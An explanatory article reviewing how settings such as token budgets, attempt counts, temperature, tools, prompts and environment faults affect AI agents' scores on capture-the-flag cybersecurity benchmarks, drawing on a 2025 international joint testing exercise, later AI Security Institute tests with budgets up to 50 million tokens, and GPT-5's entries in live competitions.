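When two CTF scores come from setups that differ in several ways, nobody can tell which setting caused the gap. In 2025, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science changed one setting at a time, keeping the others fixed. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

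Singapore led one strand of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the other, on cybersecurity. AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests on two openly released language models, identified only as Model E and Model F. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the tests. AISI's summary of the project, *International joint testing exercise*, explains that the main aim was to study testing methods, not to measure the models.

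### The design

The agents attempted the 40 Cybench challenges and 79 of the 100 challenges in InterCode-CTF, the high-school benchmark. The evaluators started from one standard setup and varied it as follows:

| Setting | Standard value | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit per attempt | 2.5 million | 5 million |
| Attempts per challenge | 10 | Fewer, by recalculation |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.55, 0.85, 1.0, 1.15 |
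| Tools | Bash and Python | No Bash tools; no Python tool |
| Prompt | Standard | Extra reasoning instructions; step-by-step reasoning with a worked example |

The prompt tests were an exception because they used a temperature of 1.0 for every prompt, including the standard one. With the standard prompt in these tests, Model E solved an average of 67.5% of InterCode-CTF and 10.5% of Cybench, and Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%.

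### Doubling the token limit

Raising the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens brought almost no extra solves. This is surprising at first, because Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts and about 22% of the time on InterCode-CTF. Model F ran out in 19% of its failed Cybench attempts and about 4% of the time on InterCode-CTF.

Judging by the logs, Model E often kept going without making progress. In 55% of its attempts, it gave nearly identical reasoning at two consecutive steps, and in 29% it made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row. The figures for Model F were 4% and 12%. One agent wrote at step 71 that it was giving up, then wrote the same words again at step 72.

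The scaffold included a tool for giving up. With the standard prompt, Model F abandoned about 40% of its failed attempts, compared with less than 10% for Model E. Raising the limit doesn't help an agent that gives up long before reaching it.

Unlike the studies with a $3 limit, this one tested a higher limit directly. But the evaluators have no results for Model F on Cybench at 5 million tokens. They could also easily have missed a rise in the success rate from 10% to 13%. With 400 attempts at each limit and a success rate of about 10%, the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to two percentage points.

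The evaluators estimated scores at lower limits by recalculating them from the same attempts, much as *TestEvo-Bench* did for a $1 limit, so one set of runs produced a whole capability curve. On InterCode-CTF, Model F passed 50% with only 125,000 tokens, and both models' gains slowed sharply after about 150,000. On Cybench, both models were still at around 5% after about 150,000 tokens. Scores on both benchmarks had largely levelled off before 1 million tokens. The method cannot estimate scores at limits above the highest one tested, and AISI's later tests found that newer models gained much more from large budgets.

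### Five attempts or ten

Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten attempts reduced it little more than five did.

Both models solved many of the 79 InterCode challenges in some attempts but not others: 39 (49%) for Model E and 45 (57%) for Model F. With ten attempts per challenge, these shares equal the difference between pass@10 and pass^10, which requires every attempt to succeed.

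An imaginary agent shows why the uncertainty might level off. Suppose it has a 50% chance on half of the 79 challenges, always solves 35% of them and never solves the other 15%. Its average success rate is 60%, and the standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Attempts per challenge | For these 79 challenges | For similar challenges in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
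| 10 | 1.3 | 4.0 |

The last column hardly changes after five attempts because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of challenges. With unlimited attempts it would still be 3.8. The middle column keeps falling, and it applies when an evaluator changes a setting and repeats the same challenges.

The number of repeats needed therefore depends on the question. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) examined coding agents repeating a single task many times. Detecting the benefit of a model upgrade would take about 21 runs with each version, and telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113. Estimating the success rate on a single challenge also takes many attempts. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports wide confidence intervals for individual questions even after 64 trials of each. If an agent solves a challenge in five of ten attempts, the 95% Wilson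 interval for its true success rate is 24% to 76%. With 32 successes in 64 attempts, the interval is 38% to 62%.

### Temperature

Raising the temperature from the lowest setting (0.55) to the highest (1.15) reduced Model E's average score on InterCode-CTF by 39%, while Model F's success rate hardly changed. Seah and colleagues write that Model E did best at around 0.85 and 1.0, which suggests that much of the fall came at 1.15.

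The report's list of key findings gives the opposite result, with Model F as the one whose accuracy declined, and UK AISI repeats this in its summary. The labels are probably swapped in both places, since the detailed temperature results, the statistical analysis and the study of tool use all point to Model E.

Model E's score fell between the lowest and highest temperatures, while the number of different tool calls it made rose by 142%. More random choices might have helped it find unusual solutions, but the extra variety may instead have led it to try more wrong approaches. The failures could also explain the variety, since an agent that hasn't found the flag keeps working and so makes more calls.

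Seah and colleagues suggest that Model F's other settings protected it. It had a top-p of 0.95 and chose only among the 64 most likely tokens (a setting called top-k), while Model E had no such restrictions. Nobody tested this explanation by swapping the settings, and other evidence only partly supports it. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), a small Qwen model repaired software under different restrictions. At a temperature of 1, it solved 33% to 37% of the tasks whichever restriction applied. At 1.5, it solved none without a restriction, 3% with top-k and 1% with top-p, but 45% with a newer method that cuts off unlikely tokens more effectively. Restrictions can therefore matter a great deal at high temperatures, but top-k and top-p, the kinds Model F used, did little in that test.

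Temperature affects other models differently. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of software tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at 0.2 and at zero. Using the same temperature for every model may therefore disadvantage some of them.

### Removing tools and rewriting prompts

To remove a tool, the evaluators took away the agent's direct access to Bash or Python but left both programs installed. The prompt still listed the missing tool. The agents usually found a simple workaround, such as starting Python from Bash or running Bash commands from a Python script. So the test measured how well agents coped without direct access to one of the tools, not how well they did without Bash or Python altogether.

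Success rates fell somewhat when either tool was missing. Model E's fell more without the Bash tools than without the Python tool, while Model F's fell by about the same amount in both cases. Both models also used far more tokens. Without the Python tool, Model E used 604 million more tokens on InterCode-CTF and Model F used 372 million more. Seah and colleagues report these as increases of 13 and 120 times.

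The rise is plausible, but the multiples don't fit the rest of the report. A 13-fold rise of 604 million tokens implies that Model E originally used about 50 million on the whole benchmark. But it failed roughly 250 of its 790 attempts, and if 22% of those failures reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens, the attempts that reached the limit alone used about 140 million. Perhaps the two analyses counted tokens differently.

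New prompts didn't help either model. The average success rates were:

| Model and benchmark | Standard prompt | Extra reasoning instructions | Step by step, with an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E, InterCode-CTF | 67.5% | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| Model F, InterCode-CTF | 56.5% | 55.6% | 50.8% |
| Model E, Cybench | 10.5% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| Model F, Cybench | 8.2% | not given | 7.7% |

Asking Model E for more reasoning increased the number of messages it wrote in successful attempts, from about 16 with the standard prompt to 19 with either of the other prompts.

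### One regression for all the settings

The evaluators also analysed all the results together with HiBayES, a statistical framework from AISI. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, designed it for tests with few results and several layers, such as attempts within challenges and challenges within benchmarks. It uses a regression, which estimates the effect of each setting while allowing for the others. In outline, the one in the exercise was:

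log-odds of success = challenge + language model + tokens + tools + prompt + temperature + (language model × temperature)

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability, chosen so that effects can be added. An effect of +1 raises a 50% chance to 73%, or a 10% chance to 23%. The last term lets temperature affect the two language models differently.

The regression is hierarchical, so the estimate for one challenge also draws on the results for others in the same benchmark. If an agent solves a Cybench challenge in two of three attempts but almost never solves the others, the estimate for that challenge will be below two-thirds, because the two successes may have been lucky. The other results affect the estimate less as the number of attempts at the challenge increases. UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a short introduction to the method, reports that the method also worked well on tasks that agents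 always or never solved, which are common in CTF benchmarks.

The method is Bayesian. It starts from the assumption that each setting probably has little or no effect, then updates that assumption using the results. For each effect it produces a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the assumptions are right.

The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Model E did somewhat better than Model F, though their intervals overlapped slightly. Temperature had a clear effect on Model E. Prompts and tools had no significant effect.

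### Why the analyses seem to disagree

The last result, "no significant effect", means only that the evidence didn't rule out an effect of zero. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the falls in the separate analyses, such as Model E's drop from 67.5% to 62.0% with extra reasoning instructions. Luettgau and colleagues treat partly overlapping intervals as inconclusive. They accept two results as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other, but this rule is risky with little data, because a very wide interval can contain almost any other interval.

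The regression also used a single effect for each tool or prompt change across both language models and both benchmarks. If losing the Bash tools hurt Model E but barely affected Model F, the estimate would fall somewhere in between. Temperature was the only one of these settings with a separate term for each model, and the only one with a clear effect.

The drops on InterCode-CTF look too large to be chance. Across repeated attempts at the benchmark, the standard deviation of the success rate was 4.5 points for Model E with extra reasoning instructions and 5.5 points for Model F with the worked example. If results with the standard prompt varied as much, the difference between two ten-attempt averages would have a standard error of about 2.0 points for Model E and 2.5 for Model F. The drops were 5.5 and 5.7 points, or between two and three standard errors. Some scepticism is warranted because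 these are the largest differences among several comparisons, but the new prompts probably did hurt performance on these 79 challenges. The regression gives no good reason to expect the same from other models or benchmarks.

An earlier study of InterCode-CTF, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), also found mostly small effects. Its starting agent solved 81 of 85 challenges within five attempts each, and the researchers then changed one part at a time. Removing either the extra software packages or the planning step reduced the total to 78, and cutting the step limit from 30 to 10 reduced it to 77. Returning to the benchmark's original way of reading the agent's commands reduced it to 73, and using a weaker model for most of the work reduced it to 71. Allowing five attempts probably hid some of the effect of these changes, because an agent that failed once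 had four more chances.

### Faults in the test environments

Some attempts failed because of problems with the environment. The evaluators searched the InterCode logs for phrases such as "Timeout" and "Service unavailable" and found them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's.

They examined two challenges in detail. In Task 7, the agent needed to download a file from the internet, which the test environment didn't allow, although the file opened normally in a web browser. Both models failed all ten attempts. In Task 79, the description referred to a file called encrypt.txt, but the real file was encrypt.py. Seah and colleagues blame this mistake for four failures in ten attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reproduces the description, including the error, as an example of a typical challenge. Turtayev and colleagues' best agent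 solved the challenge, so the mistake doesn't make it impossible.

These two faults lowered the scores only slightly. Task 7 accounted for 1.3 points per model, and four lost attempts at Task 79 accounted for half a point. Based on the keyword counts, suspected faults could have had a much larger effect. If every failed attempt with a suspected fault had succeeded, Model E's score would rise from 67.5% to about 72% and Model F's from 56.5% to about 74%, which would reverse their order.

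That is an extreme assumption, and the keyword search was crude. Both models faced the same challenges in the same environment, so the gap between 40% and 13% must come partly from what the agents did. An agent can cause a timeout by running a very slow command, for example. The evaluators also used a language model to scan the logs, and it flagged failed internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest InterCode challenges but very few of the easier ones. Missing internet access may have made those challenges hard, but an agent that is stuck is also more likely to look for help online.

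Evaluators can check for such faults in advance. In Cybench, Zhang and colleagues used an automatic probe to make sure that each challenge's server was running and that the agent could reach it. Repairing old challenges is harder. Lee and colleagues found that 26 of 210 challenges from the NYU benchmark appeared to need changes. They rebuilt 11 but could not recover another five because essential files no longer existed. Five more were probably working as intended, with fake flags or odd error messages as part of the puzzle.

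Excluding faulty challenges can make scores hard to compare, because evaluators disagree about which ones to exclude. *InterCode* (2023) introduced 100 challenges. Turtayev and colleagues kept 85 of them, Zhuo and colleagues excluded nine, and *Dynamic Risk Assessments* excluded ten. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a ready-made version for AISI's Inspect program, keeps 78 and leaves out Task 7 because it needs the internet. GPT-5.1 solved 70 challenges on that version, which is a score of 89.7% but would be 70% on the original benchmark.

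### What two models and two benchmarks can show

Results from two models are enough to disprove a general rule. Model E ran out of tokens in most of its failed attempts but gained almost nothing from a higher limit, so evaluators can't conclude that a limit is too low just because agents often reach it. Likewise, one model whose results change a lot with temperature is enough to show that the setting can matter.

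But results from two models aren't enough to show that prompts, tools or larger budgets generally make little difference. Seah and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other model families or to larger, closed models. Both models were also much weaker than the best models of early 2026. In the Inspect Evals tests that February, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 93.6% of InterCode-CTF with a limit of only 50 messages per attempt.

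The benchmarks also limit what can be concluded from the results. Agents scored around 10% on Cybench, so a harmful change could lower the score by at most about 10 percentage points, and a helpful one had to make an agent solve challenges that were mostly far beyond it.

Changing one setting at a time also can't reveal changes that help only in combination. A higher token limit might have helped Model F if the prompt had discouraged the model from giving up, but nobody tested the two changes together.

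Seah and colleagues recommend that evaluators check, before a full test, that agents have everything they need to finish each challenge. They also suggest setting the token limit beyond the point where a comparable model stops improving, and trying settings such as temperature on a few challenges first. Such a trial can reveal a large drop like Model E's, but it is too noisy for fine adjustments. With five challenges and ten attempts at each, the standard error can be as high as seven percentage points.

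## The AI Security Institute's tests with budgets of up to 50 million tokens

When the joint exercise raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million, its two models solved almost no extra challenges. AISI's own tests in 2026 allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and newer models kept finding more flags as the limit rose. The budget affected how capable the models looked and how fast they seemed to be improving.

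### Three publications and their setup

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that each had run some of its private security tests with much larger budgets than usual. In June, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI combined the institute's CTF results with new tests in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and academic exam questions. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* added estimates of how the budget affects time horizons.

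The June paper covers 71 CTF challenges in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between April 2025 and April 2026, attempted them under these rules:

- Each model had five attempts per challenge.
- Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, counting input, output and reasoning.
- When the conversation grew too long, the software replaced earlier parts with a summary (compaction).
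- The agent learned whether it had solved the challenge, but got no hints about partial progress.

Irregular limited steps instead of tokens. It allowed 1,000 per attempt, compared with 15 in the original Cybench tests.

AISI collected the CTF results before the paper's other experiments and always gave the agents feedback on correctness, so these results don't show how much the feedback helped. McFadyen and colleagues tested this on the other benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, allowing further submissions raised the share of attempts that succeeded by 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 points without it. On TerminalBench, where the agent works in a Linux terminal much as it does in a CTF, the gains were 12 and 8 points, and feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success. An agent in a terminal can often test its own work,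 which may make outside feedback less useful.

### Why long attempts need compaction

The smallest context limit among the models in the June paper's main experiment was 200,000 tokens. The imaginary agent from earlier, which keeps its full history and adds 1,000 tokens per step, would reach that limit after 200 steps, having used about 20 million tokens in total. Without compaction, it could not use the remaining 30 million of a 50-million-token budget.

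In the main experiment, the software summarized the conversation whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. With that rule and very short summaries, the imaginary agent would get about 770 steps from 50 million tokens and about 70 from 2.5 million. It would get only 11 times as many steps from 20 times as many tokens because it rereads more text in later steps. Less than 1% of the 50 million tokens would be new text from the model.

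Compaction also makes token totals a more consistent measure of work. *When Agents Slow Down*, a September 2026 study that gave agents 100 million tokens per task, counts cached input in full. It justifies this by arguing that the context limit caps how much an agent can reread at each step, so over a long run the total grows in proportion to the uncached tokens. In a short run without compaction, total and uncached tokens can grow at very different rates.

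A summary may leave out something the agent needs later, such as a failed approach that it then tries again. None of AISI's three publications compares long CTF attempts with and without compaction, so the effect of compaction on the scores is unknown.

### From finished attempts to a capability curve

As in the joint exercise, AISI ran each attempt once at the highest limit and calculated the scores at lower limits from the same results. McFadyen and colleagues define the curve as follows. For attempt i, let sᵢ be 1 if the agent found the flag and 0 if it didn't, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens it had used when it succeeded. Then

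Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

S(t) = (1/N) × the sum of Sᵢ(t) over all N attempts

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a challenge. Three succeed, after 3 million, 4 million and 20 million tokens, and the other two reach the limit of 50 million without success. The solve rate is 0% at a limit of 2.5 million, 40% at 4 million and 60% at 20 million or more. An evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million would conclude that the agent couldn't solve the challenge.

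The scores at lower limits, like the $1 recalculation in *TestEvo-Bench*, may understate how well an agent would do if it knew its budget and paced itself.

A curve calculated this way can never fall, because an attempt that finds the flag counts as a success at every higher limit. If the limit in the example rose to 100 million, the three successes would remain and either of the two failures might become a success. The 60% is therefore a lower bound on the success rate those attempts would have had with more tokens. If the curve is still rising at the limit, that rate would probably be higher than 60%, because some attempts were succeeding until just before the cut-off. A flat curve suggests that more tokens would not help with the same scaffold, though the model might do better with another one.

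To decide whether a curve is still rising, McFadyen and colleagues compare the solve rate at the limit with the rate at half the limit:

g = (S(50 million) − S(25 million)) / log₁₀ 2

The growth rate g is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. In these tests, a curve counts as still rising if g is at least 1, as it was for all ten models on the CTF challenges.

The test is easy to pass. Five attempts at each of 71 challenges make 355 attempts, so one extra solve adds 0.28 percentage points to the solve rate. Two solves between 25 and 50 million tokens are enough to give g a value of 1.9. The result shows that no model had completely stopped finding flags, but a model could pass the test and still gain little from a larger budget.

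### What the larger budgets revealed

In the March tests, AISI found that the solve rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or roughly 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt.

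About 8% of the challenges were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. On a suite of 71, that would be five or six challenges. The average solve rate may have risen by much less than eight percentage points. If a model solved six more challenges with the larger budget, but each in only one of five attempts, its solve rate would rise by 1.7 points. These extra solves may still matter more than the average for a risk assessment, because they are the hardest challenges the model has solved.

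These long attempts were fairly cheap. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's averaged less than $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, though a few hard challenges came close to $100. At $10 per attempt, testing one model five times on each of 71 challenges costs about $3,550. A $3 limit, which many academic studies use, would have stopped a typical attempt well before AISI's limit did.

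Larger budgets help more with some kinds of task than others. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model in the June paper stopped improving within the usual budget. Kassianik and colleagues found a similar contrast within security. More computation helped their agents do better at CTFs, but success at investigating attacks as a defender depended more on careful use of tools and data. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work and recover from mistakes, as it can in a CTF.

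### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A model can score higher than its predecessor by solving new challenges, by solving the same ones more often, or by finishing them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately:

- reach: the share of challenges that the model solves in at least two attempts
- reliability: the share of attempts that succeed on the challenges within its reach
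- efficiency: the number of output tokens that a successful attempt uses on those challenges

Suppose a model attempts three challenges five times each and solves the first once, the second twice and the third all five times. Its reach is two-thirds, because a single success doesn't count. Its reliability is 70%, the average of its success rates on the second and third challenges (40% and 100%). Its pass@1 is 53%, the average across all three.

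The paper compares the oldest model in the CTF tests, OpenAI's o3, with the newest, Claude Mythos Preview. It estimates that the chance that a challenge of average difficulty was within reach was 49 percentage points higher for Claude Mythos Preview, and that reliability was 22 points higher. Claude Mythos Preview's successful attempts used about a quarter as many output tokens as o3's, or about 40% as many if the comparison includes only the 27 challenges within reach of all ten models.

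The gains in reach and reliability were largest on harder challenges. The efficiency gains probably were too, although the paper's guide to reading its results implies the opposite because it has the direction reversed. Under the paper's equation, a positive interaction between model generation and ease, as in the CTF results, means larger efficiency gains on harder challenges. However, few older models solved the hardest challenges, so this estimate rests on few comparisons.

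Reach and reliability also overlap more than their definitions suggest. A model with a 20% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has a 26% chance of solving it at least twice in five attempts. If its chance per attempt rises to 60%, its chance of at least two successes rises to 91%. The model's measured reach would rise sharply, although it could already solve the challenge.

AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A rising average can hide these losses, so a safety assessment that covers only the latest model may miss something an older one could do.

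### How the budget changes the trend

AISI's main measure of progress is the time horizon at an 80% success rate. Evaluators fit a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and read off the task length at which it falls to 80%. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon, measured with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

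In July, AISI recalculated the horizons at larger budgets. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million, while the horizons of the best models at the time rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours. The trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. On a logarithmic scale, that would shorten a doubling time of five months to just over three.

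Part of the explanation is that long tasks need more tokens. For 78 CTF challenges and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the time an expert needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. Token use was proportional to the expert's time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed limit therefore tends to cut off the longest tasks first. This can lower newer models' scores more, because they are more likely to solve those tasks if they get enough tokens.

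The link between human time and tokens is weaker in other data. For 500 software repair tasks, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.32 between human ratings of difficulty and the tokens agents used. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because AISI looked at the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens and at a much wider range of task lengths, both of which make a pattern easier to see. But human time is a poor guide to the budget a particular task needs.

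Mythos Preview is an exception in AISI's own results. In May, AISI reported that the model had solved all six of the longest tasks, each estimated to take an expert at least eight hours, in every attempt with the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens, so the limit wasn't cutting off its work on long tasks. This result is hard to reconcile with a two-hour horizon for the best models at the same budget, unless that figure comes from the fitted trend and not from Mythos Preview itself.

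The 14-hour figure is also uncertain. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon lies outside the measured range. AISI wrote then that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were so high that it could not calculate horizons. If a model solves nearly every task, the results don't show where its success rate would start to fall. The July estimates use a penalised fit, which can give a finite answer in such cases by favouring moderate curves, but the answer then depends partly on the penalty. The jump from two hours to 14 is still good evidence that the budget matters a great deal.

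Lyptus Research's results support the same conclusion. According to a web summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when it retried its failed tasks with 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. Some of that gain may have come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens, since the model retried only the tasks it had failed.

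A small budget can be enough to show which models perform similarly, even when it understates what they can all do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, returned to a budget of 2.5 million tokens, with five attempts at each of 70 challenges. GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. When AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and all 96 of its challenges, each open model still matched the same closed one.

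### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with 50 million tokens to spend on a challenge could allow one attempt of 50 million or ten attempts of 5 million. If S(t) is the chance that an attempt at this challenge succeeds within t tokens, the chances of finding the flag with a total budget of B are:

one attempt: S(B)

k attempts: 1 − (1 − S(B/k))^k

Suppose the long attempt has a 40% chance of success. If each short attempt has a 10% chance, at least one of ten will find the flag 65% of the time, so splitting the budget is better. If each has only a 2% chance, that falls to 18%, and the long attempt is better. The two choices are equal when a short attempt has about a 5% chance.

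Splitting the budget also gives the agent more steps in total, because each new attempt starts with a short history. The imaginary agent would get about 770 steps from one attempt of 50 million tokens and 1,000 from ten attempts of 5 million. But in every new attempt it has to repeat the early work, such as reading the files and finding out what is running on the server.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five benchmarks, but not on the CTF challenges. The scores, averaged over six models, were:

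| Benchmark | Total tokens per task | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Budget at which ten attempts became better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (terminal tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
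| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

Several short attempts helped most on exam and medical questions, which the model can answer without a long series of steps that build on each other. On the other three benchmarks, ten attempts became the better choice only near the top of the tested range. The gains there are also small and should be treated with caution, particularly for FrontierMath, which was tested on only 12 problems.

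Newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several attempts. On TerminalBench, Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. The same was true of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on FrontierMath. This fits the evidence that newer models make better use of long attempts.

TerminalBench is the closest of the five to a CTF, but it is still too different to show what would happen on AISI's challenges. Fresh starts might help more on CTFs, because an agent can waste a long attempt on a wrong idea about where the weakness lies. They might also help less, because agents found some flags only after more than 10 million tokens, and attempts of 5 million would have missed them. AISI's five attempts per challenge are enough to compare one attempt of 50 million tokens with five of 10 million, which would partly answer the question.

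### Cost per success

In December 2025, Irregular proposed reporting expected cost per success alongside solve rates, which don't account for cost. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines the measure as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A low success rate can be falsely reassuring when each attempt is cheap, because an attacker may be able to afford enough failures to succeed eventually.

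The measure depends on the limit per attempt. In the earlier example, three of five attempts succeeded, after 3 million, 4 million and 20 million tokens. Using tokens in place of dollars, the cost per success at different limits would be:

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Tokens used by all five attempts | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 0 | 12.5 million | no successes |
| 4 million | 2 | 19 million | 9.5 million |
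| 10 million | 2 | 37 million | 18.5 million |
| 20 million | 3 | 67 million | 22.3 million |
| 50 million | 3 | 127 million | 42.3 million |

On subsets of their difficult challenges, AISI and Irregular found that the number of tokens used per success was lowest at an intermediate token limit, forming a roughly U-shaped curve. An agent with a very small limit uses tokens without finding anything, while one with a very large limit uses most of them on attempts that have already gone wrong.

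The lowest point shows when an attacker should give up and start again. If these five attempts are typical, an attacker who always continues to 50 million tokens will use more than four times as many per flag as one who abandons each attempt at 4 million, who will use 9.5 million on average.

AISI recommends finding this low point to measure capability without overspending. This works for estimating the cost of an attack, but it can understate the most a model can do. In the example, a limit of 4 million tokens gives the lowest cost per flag but misses one of the three successes. The problem is worse for a whole set of challenges, because the limit with the lowest overall cost per flag will suit the easy challenges and may be too low to solve any of the hard ones.

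The measure also depends heavily on prices. AISI compared costs on challenges that two models both solved in every attempt, so failures didn't add to either model's cost. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.28 at its developer's advertised price. For challenges that a model rarely solves, chance is the bigger problem. One success in 50 attempts at $10 each gives a cost of $500, but a second success would have halved it.

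### Why the joint exercise found so little

AISI's later results seem to contradict those of the joint exercise, in which it had a leading role. This may be partly because the budgets were very different. The exercise doubled the limit once, while going from 2.5 to 50 million tokens takes more than four doublings. A gain of a point or two per doubling would have fallen within the exercise's margin of error, but a gain of five points, as in AISI's example, would probably have been visible.

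The models also differed. AISI writes that until late 2025, many models stopped improving early because they lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long periods. Model E, which often repeated itself until its tokens ran out, fits this description. In the March tests, models released before November 2025 also gained less from larger budgets than newer ones did.

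The scaffold may also have affected the results. In the joint exercise, Model F often ended its attempts early by using the tool for giving up. AISI's later tests used compaction and told agents whether they had solved the challenge, which may have kept them working productively for longer.

AISI acknowledges that it can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the models. Older and newer models differed even with the same type of scaffold, which is its best evidence that the models contributed. Model generation therefore probably explains most of the gap. Running Models E and F in the newer setup would be a better test, but none of the three publications includes one.

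McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold for their main experiment and describe their results as a conservative estimate of what larger budgets can achieve. More elaborate methods, such as switching between long and short attempts during a test, might do better. AISI also warns that the March tests had too few attempts to measure success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data.

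### Results since July

AISI's newest results come from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must break into through a long series of steps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, although a setup error gave the model a head start. Some single CTF attempts in the March tests cost as much, although the tasks were much shorter.

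Better models can also make large budgets less important for ordinary challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on 22 narrow challenges, which are closer to a traditional CTF. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting software flaws, where GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 94% and 85%. The two models were almost equal at evading detection, with 52% and 51%. In a separate test on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra's successful attempts would have cost much less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same price per token. Irregular doesn't give the token or step limits for any of these tests, so readers can't tell whether a larger budget would have raised the evasion scores.

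## Agents in live competitions against the clock

In a live competition, the organisers choose the challenges and entrants have a time limit, whereas AISI chose its own challenges and set token limits. The challenges are new, so a model can't have seen their solutions in training, and solving one is good evidence that an agent can deal with an unfamiliar puzzle. An agent's rank among the hundreds of human teams competing at the same time is harder to interpret, because it also depends on who else entered, how many copies of the agent ran at once and when they started.

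### GPT-5 in three competitions

Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three online competitions, which they describe in *GPT-5 at CTFs*. They work at Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The weights in the table come from CTFtime, a website that ranks teams worldwide, and roughly indicate how demanding each event was.

| Competition | GPT-5's rank | Teams counted | CTFtime weight |
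|---|---|---|---|
| ASIS CTF qualifier | 25th | 368 | 96.29 |
| corCTF | 49th | 474 | 82.00 |
| snakeCTF qualifier | 43rd | 518 | 36.65 |

GPT-5 finished ahead of 93% of the field at the ASIS event, placing between the teams that CTFtime ranked third and seventh in the world at the time. The snakeCTF entry was a trial run.

GPT-5 competed with help from the researchers, who either pasted the challenges into ChatGPT with a short prompt or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (not the 2021 model of the same name). ChatGPT sometimes got a solution wrong but corrected it once they showed it the error message. On each of the three challenges the report describes in detail, GPT-5 needed two requests and 20 to 35 minutes.

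Reworr and colleagues don't state how many challenges GPT-5 worked on at once, how many attempts it had at each, or any limit on time, tokens or money. The only certain limit is the end of each competition, so readers can't calculate a pass@1 score or a cost per flag from the result.

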